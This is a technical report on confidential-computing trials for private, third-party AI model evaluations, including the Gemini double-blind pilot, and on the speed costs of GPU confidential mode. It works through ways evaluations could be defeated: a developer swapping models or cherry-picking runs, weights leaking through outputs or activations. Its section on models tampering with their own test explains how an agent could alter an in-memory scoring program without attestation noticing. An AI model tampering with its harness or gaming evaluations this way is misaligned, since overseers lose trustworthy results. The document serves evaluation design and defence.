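1. A researcher examined the fabricated copies and used them to write the evaluation code.
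2. The researcher submitted the code to both organisations, with policies on what it could take in, what it could give out and when it could run.
3. Anthropic and AISI each reviewed the code and the policies. They could check the enclave through Microsoft's and NVIDIA's attestation services. When they were satisfied, they signed the code.
4. The two servers sent the real model and the real test data to the enclave over encrypted connections.
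5. The enclave ran the code, returned the results to the researcher who had started the run, and shut down.

With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent almost 27 minutes writing, reading and approving a test on five rows of data. Participants also found that the process showed them too much technical detail. On the call, some said they wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

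In their 2026 paper on the Gemini trial, Trask and colleagues cite this pilot as evidence that legal agreements and code review have replaced computing overhead as the main bottleneck. The pilot is weak evidence about computing overhead, because GPT-2 could process five rows in moments on almost any hardware. It doesn't measure the legal work either. The organisers had planned to judge that burden partly by how long each organisation took to obtain internal approvals, but they didn't publish those times. A test of a real model could need far more computing and far more than 27 minutes of people's time.

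The reviewers also had an easier job than they would have with a private model, because GPT-2's architecture is public and the outside researcher could see all of it. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list hiding the architecture as future work, along with the risk that GPUs in a large cluster could leak information about a model through the timing of their messages to each other.

The pilot focused mostly on confidentiality and shared approval. The attestation covered the layers from the firmware up to the application, but the published account does not mention a hash of GPT-2 in the signed report or the score GPT-2 received. An auditor in AISI's position would have known that the agreed software was running, but would have relied on that software and Anthropic's server to supply the right model.

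In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined says the pilot provided useful feedback on security and usability but acknowledges that it "did not accomplish the central milestone", which was for two organisations to protect assets that were actually confidential. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations that keep models, data or benchmarks private, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

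### Llama-3.1 without a GPU

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues focuses much more on integrity. Its protocol hashes the model and the audit and ties both to the score. The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which don't support GPUs, so the model ran on CPUs. Memory was also limited, so the researchers compressed the model to 4 bits per weight.

They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU for multiple-choice questions, XSum for summaries and ToxicChat for harmful requests. They repeated the tests on two ordinary CPU set-ups and on an L40S, a GPU without confidential computing, which ran the model at its full 16-bit precision. The results give speed and price in terms of tokens, which are words or parts of words.

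| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

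The introduction and conclusion of the paper put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The paper's own prices give a much higher figure:

$$\frac{\$5.80}{\$0.12} \approx 48$$

The 21.7 comes from dividing $2.61 by $0.12, which compares the GPU with a CPU that has no enclave. The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as that CPU, and multiplying the two ratios gives 48 again. The body of the paper correctly describes the 21.7 as the cost of using CPUs, so the researchers seem to have made the mistake when summarising their results.

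Very little of the 48-fold overhead comes from encryption or attestation. On the same four cores, the enclave was about 10% slower than an ordinary machine. It cost twice as much per hour because the researchers had to rent an eight-core machine and leave four cores to the host. The rest of the overhead comes from using CPUs instead of GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production system on confidential GPUs would cut the overhead to as little as fivefold, but they didn't build one.

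At 1.84 tokens per second, even a modest test takes a long time in the enclave. The researchers limited each ToxicChat answer to 256 tokens. If all 500 answers reached that limit, the model would write 128,000 tokens, which would take more than 19 hours in the enclave and less than 11 minutes on the GPU. Many answers were short refusals, so the actual run must have been faster. But a test in which an agent writes thousands of tokens for each task would be impractical in the enclave.

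The enclave probably had no effect on accuracy. The same compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on ordinary CPUs, and a score near 50% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so those differences could easily be due to chance. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the GPU's higher score to its uncompressed weights and to a difference in how much text the model could process at once.

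The gap between 51.4% and 58.9% may also be smaller than it looks. Some of the model's answers were not a clear A, B, C or D, and excluding them raises the enclave's score to 57.4%. The paper also gives a second GPU score, 54.6%, without explaining it clearly. If 54.6% counts unclear answers as wrong and 58.9% excludes them, a fair comparison would be 51.4% with 54.6%, or 57.4% with 58.9%. Because the enclave's score changes by six points depending on how unclear answers are treated, a certificate for this test would need to fix that rule in advance. It would also need to record how many prompts the harness skipped, because the prototype dropped any that were too long for the model.

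The researchers, all at the University of Cambridge, chose an open model and public benchmarks for this trial, and nobody took the role of developer or auditor. Anyone who accepted their results would also have to trust Amazon, which designs the Nitro hardware and runs the cloud.

### Looking inside a much larger model

The third trial ran a model almost a hundred times larger and gave the auditor access to more than its answers. Alejandro Tlaie Boria, at the Brussels AI policy think tank Pour Demain, was studying how outside auditors could examine the inside of a developer's model without obtaining its weights. The main public account, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), comes from Tinfoil, whose confidential-computing platform Tlaie used. Because it describes the company's own product, its more general statements about what the product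 guarantees need some caution.

Tlaie's trial used GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on eight H200s. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 744 billion parameters takes up

$$744 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 1{,}488 \text{ GB}$$

but eight H200s have only about 1,128 GB between them. The trial therefore almost certainly used a compressed copy, and a certificate would have to identify that copy, not just "GLM-5.1". Even so, it showed that a very large model can run in confidential mode across several GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues had written a year earlier that confidential GPUs offered "no multi-GPU support".

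The auditor used vllm-lens, an open-source library from the UK's AI Security Institute. It attaches small pieces of code, called hooks, to a model's layers and copies out their activations, the intermediate numbers the model calculates to produce each word. Auditors want activations because they can reveal things that a model's answers don't. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a design very similar to Pour Demain's, gives suppressed abilities and incompletely removed dangerous knowledge as examples of what ordinary testing can miss. Auditors could also use such a tool to look for internal signs that a model has recognised a test.

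Pour Demain's full design would let auditors read activations and also change them to see how the model's behaviour shifts. Auditors could also track which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle each word and calculate how strongly each part of a prompt affects the answer. An auditor who changes the activations is no longer testing the model that customers use, so the certificate should state which hooks were active and what they did.

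The trial mainly produced timings. With the hooks attached, confidential computing made the model about a third slower, mostly because of how the hooks work rather than the hardware. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) reports an overhead of 5–7% for a model of this size, which agrees with Tinfoil's figure for ordinary use. McCann-Sayles and Verma report no finding about GLM-5.1's behaviour. They write that auditors using the system know they are testing the correct weights, but they don't say which hashes the attestation contained or who compared them with a published value.

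Reading activations creates a new problem for the developer, because activations can give away weights. In the simplest kind of layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

$$y = Wx$$

If $x$ contains 6,000 numbers, an auditor who has copied $x$ and $y$ for 6,000 sufficiently different words can solve for every weight in $W$. This is harder in practice because real layers are more complicated, rounding introduces errors, and a hook might copy only some of these values. Even so, a developer would be unwise to let an auditor export unlimited activations from a private model.

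Pour Demain's answer is to control and monitor everything that leaves the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that Pour Demain demonstrated this layer too, but they don't describe any attempt to get past it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which presents a similar design, rates the confidential hardware as "production-ready" but says the part that gives auditors their access still "requires implementation and empirical validation". That seems a fair description of the idea's current state. With an open model, nobody needed to worry about what left the enclave, since the auditor could have downloaded the weights.

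OpenMined and Pour Demain presented the timings and a proposal for a European pilot in Brussels in November 2026, and invited staff from the EU's AI Office to join the discussion. Under the EU's AI Act, independent evaluators are expected to test the most capable models, but OpenMined says they can usually only send prompts and read answers. Tlaie has led OpenMined's work on AI audits since September 2026, so the groups behind the first and third trials now overlap.

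### TikTok's ManaTEE

ManaTEE is an open-source framework that TikTok started in 2024 and that now belongs to the Linux Foundation's Confidential Computing Consortium. Sun and Choi explain in *ManaTEE* how a company could use it to run the evaluation software lm-evaluation-harness on a private model. They name Intel TDX and AMD SEV as suitable TEEs but don't mention GPUs. They also don't name a model or report any scores or timings, so their post is better evidence of a design than of a completed trial.

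According to Sun and Choi, the TEE signs the results together with a nonce and hashes of the model and the evaluation script. Unlike the published account of the 2024 pilot, this list identifies the model, but it omits the test data. lm-evaluation-harness normally downloads its datasets when a test starts, so the same script could run on different questions unless it specifies the exact version of the dataset.

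Sun and Choi also explain that the model's hash goes into a field called eat_nonce, which is meant to hold a nonce under the standard that defines it. A model's hash is the same in every run, so if the field held nothing else, a developer could present last month's report as today's. The signed material is supposed to include a real nonce as well, and an auditor should check that it does.

Sun and Choi's post claims two protections that the design doesn't fully provide. They want collaborators to be confident that results weren't "faked, modified, or cherry-picked", but they describe no way to count runs, so a developer could still run an evaluation twenty times and publish only the best result. They also write that even a malicious script can't get the model out of the TEE. Isolation stops a script from sending the weights over the network, but the script could still write some of them into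 its results, which the TEE then signs and releases. To prevent this, somebody has to read the script or limit what it can output.

### Nobody tried to cheat

All four projects put the model and the test together in a TEE and let only the results out. They also agree that this doesn't require special evaluation software. Standard tools such as PySyft, llama.cpp (which ran the model in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype) and lm-evaluation-harness can work inside a TEE, although vllm-lens runs much slower there.

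The trials differ in how they stop secrets from leaving with the results. In the 2024 pilot, both sides read the code. Schnabl and colleagues keep the audit code secret from the developer and allow it to output only one combined result. If that result is a count of bad answers out of 500, it has 501 possible values and can carry about nine bits of information, far too little to steal a model. The limit works only if the enclave enforces it, since a result that could be any file could contain many of the model's weights. Pour Demain's auditors need much larger outputs, so its design has to include a way to inspect them.

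None of the four accounts describes a participant trying to defeat the system, for example by loading a different model after agreeing on one, changing the scoring after the review, reusing an old report, or smuggling weights out in a result. Schnabl and colleagues argue, reasonably, that their protocol would prevent some of these attacks, but their experiments measured speed, cost and benchmark scores. Jin and colleagues tested whether the checks on their guardrail system would catch altered code, responses and signed reports. Similar tests on an evaluation certificate would be cheap to run with a public model.

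A harder test would pay one team to play the developer and reward it for getting a false score past the auditor. That team could own the machine, write part of the software and choose when to restart a run, as a real developer might. The organisers could also plant a fault in the evaluation code and count how many reviewers notice it. The 2024 pilot measured how quickly two cooperative organisations could approve some code, but not how often they would approve code they should have rejected. Pressure to shorten the 27 minutes could easily make such mistakes more common.

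## The 2026 trial with a proprietary Gemini model

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that used private sets of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. "Frontier-class" is generous for a model that was more than a year old and the cheapest in its family. But Google has never released the model's weights, so both sides had real secrets to protect, whereas the 2024 forerunner used only public assets.

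*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls the conflict between the two sides the mutual privacy problem. Evaluators have usually relied on contracts and promises not to log their prompts, but prompts can still leak into training data by accident. Xu and colleagues (2024), whom Trask and colleagues cite, found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark data.

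### The participants and the machine

Two evaluators tested the model, one after the other. The first was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute is "not trying to be the auditors exactly" but plans pilots to get auditing started.

AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* The prompts AVERI used came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI staff had helped define what counts as a bad answer, but MLCommons had not shared the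 prompts widely, even with the people who wrote those definitions.

The second evaluator was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, the country's Digital Trust Centre and a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, together serve as the institute. Trask and colleagues give the institute's run only a few sentences and don't say who graded the answers, so most of the evidence concerns AVERI's run.

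The model ran in Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service that runs software in a CVM and attests to it. The CVM used Intel TDX and one H100 with 80 GB of memory. It contained OpenMined's PySyft, Google's software for running Gemini, and NVIDIA's attestation tools. Google's model server received requests through local sockets, which connect programs on the same machine.

One GPU was enough because Flash-Lite is small. A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take up 2,000 GB and need at least 25 such GPUs. Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of many machines.

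All the first-hand accounts come from organisations that took part in the trial. Of the paper's 30 authors, 15 list Google as an employer, and the rest belong to AVERI, OpenMined, MLCommons or the Singapore institute. Trask lists both Google and OpenMined, whose software mediated between Google and the evaluators.

### From the agreement to the result

Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure in seven steps:

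1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, which is the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code. They agree to work together.
2. One party launches the protected machine and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the machine off, but no other privilege.
3. Each party uses PySyft to request a signed hash of the machine's software.
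4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock model or benchmark for the other to practise on. Parties that use a standard interface can skip this step.
5. Each party uploads its real assets and code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it. The syft-restrict tool attests that the blacked-out parts call only approved functions.
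7. Once both parties have approved, the machine runs the code and releases the result to one or both of them, as they chose when submitting the code.

The paper doesn't say who launched the machine for the Gemini trial. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises a report on the trial by AVERI's Carly Tryens, refers to "Google's enclave". That could mean that Google launched the machine, or only that it ran in Google's cloud. Who launched it matters less than usual here, because Google could switch off a machine in its own cloud no matter who had rented it.

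The approvals protect each side from the other's code. Google could refuse evaluation code that copied weights into the results, and AVERI could refuse inference code that sent prompts to Google. The accounts differ on when the approvals happened. According to MINT Research, the parties approved the code before the prompts and weights entered the machine. In the seven steps, the upload comes before the review. The prompts would then be in the machine while AVERI was still deciding whether to trust the code, and only PySyft's block on unapproved code would protect them. An evaluator should insist on approving the code before uploading any prompts.

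The third step could also reveal an evaluator's prompts to Google when the model being tested is Google's. Trask and colleagues suggest running the PySyft client in Google Colab, which normally runs on Google's servers, so any prompts loaded there would reach Google in readable form. They do not say what AVERI used.

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers, and had its own staff grade them. AILuminate's official tests use a group of specially tuned models as judges, so AVERI's grades wouldn't be directly comparable with published AILuminate grades. Google had no say in the grades, which makes the result more independent, but it also can't check them. If AVERI misjudged an answer, Google would have no transcript to support an objection, and it can fix a real failure only with the details AVERI decides to share.

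### Three gaps between the method and the trial

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three places where the trial fell short of the method they describe.

| What the method requires | What happened in the trial |
|---|---|
| Each side can read the other's code, or a tool checks the hidden parts | AVERI could not inspect some of Google's inference code, and the tool could not check it |
| Anyone can rebuild the software above the chip maker's firmware | Outsiders can't reproduce individual builds of the guest operating system |
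| Each party verifies the attestation report independently | Google's services signed and verified the report |

The first gap arose because Gemini depends on Google's own implementations of some functions. The team had wanted to run it with only layers from open-source libraries, but judged that replacing the proprietary parts would take too much engineering for this project. AVERI knew about the problem and accepted the set-up.

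The second gap is narrower. The guest operating system's source code is open, Google publishes its reference values, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build needs private signing keys, so an evaluator can compare the machine's measurement with Google's published value but can't calculate that value from the source.

The third gap is that AVERI had to rely on Google's services to confirm that Google's machine was genuine. This contradicts the paper's own account of how verification should work, in which nobody has to trust a central service.

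### One company in several roles

The paper's security argument is that a cloud provider can cheat only by colluding with the chip maker. This is reasonable when the provider is a third party, but in this trial Google ran the cloud and also developed the model, operated the verification service, built the guest operating system and wrote the hidden inference code.

A dishonest Google could therefore have tried to get AVERI's prompts in at least three ways, none of which needs help from Intel or NVIDIA:

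- Google's verification service could have approved an ordinary machine as a protected one. AVERI would then have encrypted its prompts with a key that Google could use to read them.
- Google could have built a guest operating system that differed from the public source code, and published the matching reference value.
- The hidden inference code could have copied the prompts and sent them out. Using local sockets doesn't stop a program from also opening a network connection, so something else in the machine has to block it. The paper doesn't describe how the trial did this.

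There is no sign that Google did any of these things. Each would have required its staff to deceive their partners and risk the company's reputation over a few prompts in a pilot. But ruling them out here still depends on judging Google's motives, which the collusion argument is supposed to make unnecessary.

The trial gives much better protection against accidents. If the software worked as described, the prompts were readable only at AVERI's end and inside the protected machine, so an engineer who carelessly saved the traffic would have saved only encrypted data. This improves on a promise not to log, and accidental leakage is one of the main problems the paper addresses.

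The trial provides less evidence about protecting weights, because an ordinary online service also keeps them from the evaluator. The weights stayed in Google's own cloud, so the trial doesn't show that a developer would trust its weights to somebody else's hardware. The new risk for Google was that AVERI's code would run next to the weights, and the main defence was reviewing that code.

Running the model in a neutral company's cloud, such as the Microsoft cloud used in the 2024 pilot, would restore more of the original argument. But the hardware would then have to protect Google's weights from Microsoft, and Google might well refuse. An easier improvement would be to give AVERI the original reports signed by the Intel and NVIDIA chips, so it could check them itself or through Intel's verification service. This would make it much harder to pass off an ordinary machine as a protected one.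 Neither change would make the hidden inference code easier to inspect.

### Which model produced the answers

Keeping the prompts secret made the evaluation more trustworthy. If the secrecy held, Google can't have trained Flash-Lite on those prompts. Google also couldn't read the answers, so it had no easy way to tell that a run was going badly and restart it. To publish only the best of twenty runs, a developer would need the scores, which AVERI had in this trial. This safeguard would disappear if the agreement between the parties let the developer see the scores and block publication.

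The published evidence doesn't establish which model AVERI tested. The weights were streamed into the machine as the software started, so a measurement of the software doesn't cover them. Trask and colleagues describe no published hash of the weights and no signed statement that ties the model, prompts and answers together. Google could have loaded a more cautious version of Flash-Lite without changing the software measurements. The hidden inference code could also have contained an extra filter that customers don't get, and outsiders have to trust Google that neither happened.

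The paper is also unclear about which versions of AILuminate's test materials were used. It cites version 1.0 of the prompts in one place and version 1.4 of the hazard definitions in another. Both may be correct, since AVERI could have graded older prompts by newer rules. A certificate with hashes of the prompts and the grading rules would have settled which versions AVERI used.

Neither the paper nor Google DeepMind's announcement gives a score, so there is no published result for a certificate to support. The paper also doesn't report how many prompts AVERI used, how fast the model ran, or how long the legal agreements and code review took. Its figure of less than 5% for the overhead of confidential computing comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post by Apsey and colleagues, not from a measurement of Gemini.

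As a further check, the participants could run a few thousand of AILuminate's public practice prompts in the protected machine and through Google's ordinary service, then publish both scores. A large gap would show that something differed between the two set-ups, and the check wouldn't use up any secret prompts. Similar scores wouldn't prove that the weights were identical, and Google could prepare a substitute that behaves normally on prompts it already knows.

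### Models that tamper with their own test

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also help with tests of highly capable models, for example in cybersecurity. They write that if such a model tried to alter its harness, weights or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine "would immediately come to a halt". The Gemini trial didn't test this idea, because the model only answered prompts.

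Attestation alone would not work this way, because the machine hashes its software only as it loads. Suppose a machine starts at 10:00 and the evaluator checks its report at 10:05. At 10:30 an agent with command-line access finds the scoring program in memory and changes one of its functions. Nothing hashes that memory again, so a new report at 11:00 would contain the same measurements. Changing the weights in the GPU's memory wouldn't affect the GPU's report either, because that report never covered them.

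A mismatch also doesn't stop a machine. The verifier detects it and decides how to respond, for example by refusing to send secrets. By the time an agent is running, the machine already has the weights and the prompts.

The machine's software would have to detect the change and then shut the machine down. Linux can do this for files on a read-only disk by checking each block against a known hash when reading it. That would catch an agent that edited the harness on disk, but not one that edited it in memory. A stronger design would run the agent's tools in one CVM and keep the harness and weights in another, so the agent would have to break out of its own CVM to reach them. The evaluator could check both CVMs' reports before the test, but those reports wouldn't show a later break-out.

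## What confidential computing costs in speed

Confidential-computing mode can slow a model by about 1% or by about half, depending on the work and the software. Calculations on the GPU run at nearly normal speed because a firewall protects the GPU's memory, which lets the data inside it stay unencrypted. The slowdown comes from communication, mostly between the CPU and the GPU, but also between GPUs when a model runs on several.

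### Where the time goes

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed matrix multiplication on a B300, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. This operation, which makes up most of a language model's work, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode. A chain of 96,000 multiplications took 7.04 seconds in confidential mode and 7.03 seconds without it.

Confidential mode makes moving data between the CPU and GPU much slower. A GPU normally reads directly from the CPU's memory, but then it can't read the CVM's private memory in this mode. The CPU has to encrypt the data and copy it to a shared staging area, called a bounce buffer, from which the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Results come back the same way. Yin and Wang's B300 received 11.3 GB per second this way, compared with 55.5 GB normally. An H200, from the older Hopper generation, received 10.0 GB per second, compared with 55.3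 GB normally.

The CPU also sends the GPU an instruction, called a kernel launch, to start each program. Producing one token can take hundreds of launches. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from the company Confidential.ai, measured 3.45 microseconds per launch on a B200 in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode.

Another delay comes after each token, when the CPU needs to know which token the model picked. Normally, the CPU requests a copy and prepares the next step while the copy is under way. In confidential mode, the request can block the CPU until the copy finishes (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*). The copy is tiny, but the GPU sits idle until the CPU has prepared the next step.

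These delays depend on how often the CPU and GPU communicate, and much less on how much the GPU calculates in between. If a step normally takes time $T$ and includes $n$ launches, each of which takes $\delta$ longer in confidential mode, then

$$\text{extra time} \approx \frac{n\,\delta}{T}$$

At 12 microseconds each, 185 launches add about 2.2 milliseconds to a step. That lengthens a 4.5-millisecond step by roughly 50%, but a 22-millisecond step by only 10%. Steps take longer when the model is larger or the server handles many requests together, so the relative slowdown is greatest for a small model answering one prompt at a time.

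Inference engines, the programs that run models, can avoid most launches with a CUDA graph. The engine records a sequence of GPU commands once, and the GPU can then replay it with a single launch. The Blackwell study tested this with an artificial workload of 181 launches per step. Confidential mode lengthened the step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds with separate launches, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds with a CUDA graph. The study attributes the difference to the 12 microseconds per launch, but over 181 launches that accounts for only 2.2 of the extra 3.7 milliseconds, so each launch seems to add more delay in a sequence than when measured alone.

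Real engines usually record only parts of each step, and studies differ on what slows them down. The Blackwell study attributes the slowdown in vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, to the remaining launches. Yin and Wang traced 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds of slowdown in their vLLM test to 1,138 small copies, each about 44 times slower than normal. The two studies used different GPUs and models, and Yin and Wang handled 128 requests at a time, compared with eight in the Blackwell study, so each explanation may be right for its own test.

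Splitting a model across GPUs adds more delays. Verma and Drean found that each exchange between GPUs took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on B300s and 9 to 13 on H200s, even though only the B300s encrypt that link. Confidential mode on Blackwell also disables multicast, the feature that lets the switch between the GPUs combine their partial results. Kimi K2.6, a large open model, kept 59% of its normal speed on four B300s and 46% on eight when serving a single request with vLLM. An evaluator should therefore give each copy of the model only as many GPUs as it needs.

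Loading a model sends all its weights through the bounce buffer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model, with vLLM's default method, and 8.4 seconds with a loader that uses several secure channels at once. In their abstract, they call this a 34-fold slowdown, but both times were measured in confidential mode, so the figure compares two loaders. A five-minute load matters little in an overnight test, but a good deal in a ten-minute test of 500 short prompts or in one that keeps swapping the tested model and a judge model on the same GPU.

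### Benchmarks on the H100 and H200

Some studies report lost speed and others report extra time. A run that loses 20% of its speed takes 25% longer, so the two percentages are not interchangeable. The figures below are losses of speed unless noted otherwise.

The earliest of these studies, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* from 2024, tested an H100 with 94 GB of memory and an H200 with 141 GB. It ran three models in vLLM, first with one request at a time and then with batches as large as the engine could usefully handle.

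| Model | H100, one request | H100, large batches | H200, one request | H200, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Phi-3-14B | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit | none | none | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The abstract puts the overhead below 7% for most typical queries, which fits the H100 results better than the H200 results. The result for the 70-billion-parameter model may also understate the overhead for a well-tuned model of that size. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 35 GB, which the H100 could read from its own memory roughly 100 times a second. Yet the model produced only 2.5 tokens a second, even with confidential computing off. Something else in the set-up was very slow, so a fixed delay per token would add little to the total time.

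*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examines model swapping, using one 80 GB H100 to serve three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, loaded one at a time. The researchers found each model's fastest batch size, then sent requests in 20-minute runs with several arrival patterns. Ordinary mode completed 45–70% more requests than confidential mode, equivalent to a 31–41% drop when confidential mode was on. Nearly all of that drop came from loading the models, since a loaded model processed requests at about the same rate in both modes.

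In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) kept a single model, Llama2-7B, loaded and ran it with vLLM on a 94 GB H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The speed loss fell from 7.5% to 4.4% as batch size and input length increased.

Chrapek and colleagues also compared the H100 with confidential Intel CPUs that have special circuits for matrix arithmetic. The GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the CPUs for small batches, and the costs were equal at a batch size of 128. Schnabl and colleagues found a much larger, 48-fold cost for their CPU enclave, but it had only four cores and they compared it with a cheaper GPU. A modern CPU may therefore be good enough for a small model and a short test, although Chrapek and colleagues found that the CPUs' advantage disappears as inputs get longer.

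Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured larger losses in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They used an 80 GB H100 on Google Cloud and sent requests at a fixed rate, ten a second to Mistral-7B and five a second to Qwen3-30B-A3B. Confidential mode reduced Mistral's throughput from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, a loss of 15.0%, and Qwen's from 994 to 820, a loss of 17.5%. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the confidential speed. The first token also took 22% longer to arrive from Mistral and 28% longer from Qwen.

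In a second test, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, up to 100 for Mistral and 50 for Qwen. The losses stayed between about 10% and 17%. Qwen reached its maximum speed at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, but kept getting faster until about 40 in ordinary mode. The paper doesn't name the inference engine, and the researchers did no low-level profiling, so it's hard to say why the losses were larger than in the earlier studies.

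Wang and colleagues also ran the machine with Secure Boot turned off. That probably has little effect on speed once the model is running, but an auditor shouldn't accept that configuration for a real evaluation.

### Benchmarks on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs calculate faster than Hopper GPUs, so the same delay takes up a larger share of each step. The results also vary far more with the software. The main alternative to vLLM in these tests is SGLang, another open-source engine, and NVIDIA has written patches for SGLang that suit confidential mode.

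| Study | GPUs and model | Engine and load | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell study | One B200, Qwen3-8B | Standard SGLang, 16 to 64 requests | 34–39% |
| Blackwell study | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B | Patched SGLang, 1 to 32 requests | Under 1% |
| Blackwell study | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Patched SGLang, 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| Blackwell study | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Patched SGLang, 32 requests, 256-token answers | 14% |
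| Yin and Wang | One B300, Gemma-4-31B | vLLM, 128 requests | 14% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, Gemma-4-26B-A4B | vLLM | 28% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, Kimi K2.6 | vLLM, one request | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, Kimi K2.6 | vLLM, 32 requests, long prompts | 30% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, Qwen3.5-397B | Patched SGLang, 4 to 256 requests | 1.0–7.5% |

The most important patch moves the copy of each new token to a separate thread, so the main program can prepare the next step without waiting. The first two rows of the table use different models, so the improvement between them isn't due to the patch alone. In a direct test on one GPU, the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched ordinary mode.

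Yin and Wang got part of the same benefit in vLLM by changing one setting. The engine normally copies one step's output while preparing the next, which saves time in ordinary mode but slows it down in confidential mode on a B300. Turning this overlap off raised the speed of a 27-billion-parameter model from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. An ordinary machine with the overlap also off ran at 4,153, so Yin and Wang conclude that the slowdown almost disappears. For an evaluator choosing between the two modes, the more relevant comparison is with an ordinary machine at its best setting, which reached 4,522 tokens per second. The confidential machine is still 9% slower than that.

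Safety tests often have short answers, such as a one-sentence refusal or a single letter for a multiple-choice question. In one series of the Blackwell study's tests with MiniMax-M2.7, shortening the answers from 2,048 to 256 tokens raised the speed loss from about 1% to 14%. Reading the prompt requires heavy traffic between the GPUs, and this step takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. Agent tests can also lose speed when an agent works on one task at a time, because the server then processes very small batches. The evaluator can avoid this by running many tasks side by side.

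Most of these figures come from single runs. The Blackwell study's results vary by about two percentage points from run to run, and one early test showed a 16% loss on a workload that really lost 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. The researchers turned on the GPU's debug mode to trace individual launches, but took their speed figures from separate runs without tracing.

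Most of the companies behind the Blackwell figures sell confidential computing, so they have a reason to show that it can be fast. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 throughput results in its table reach 98%, and the average is about 96%. That is still a good result, though NVIDIA measured it on its own test machine with patched software.

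Confidential mode could also affect scores slightly. It restricts the precise GPU timers that some engines use to choose the fastest version of a routine. An unpatched engine may therefore choose from meaningless timings and round results differently than in an ordinary run.

### Why reading activations costs more

How much confidential mode slows an evaluation can depend heavily on the kind of test. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that in Pour Demain's trial with GLM-5.1 on eight H200s, it added 6.7% to the running time when the model simply answered prompts and 33.4% when the vllm-lens hooks were attached.

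The hooks are written in Python and run on the CPU as the model finishes each layer. A recorded CUDA graph runs entirely on the GPU and doesn't return to Python in the middle of a step, so the hooks would never run. vllm-lens therefore turns off graph recording. The CPU then has to launch every operation separately (eager mode), and each launch takes longer in confidential mode.

The timings for a second model, which McCann-Sayles and Verma don't name, separate the effect of the hooks from the effect of eager mode:

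| How the model ran | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded commands | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
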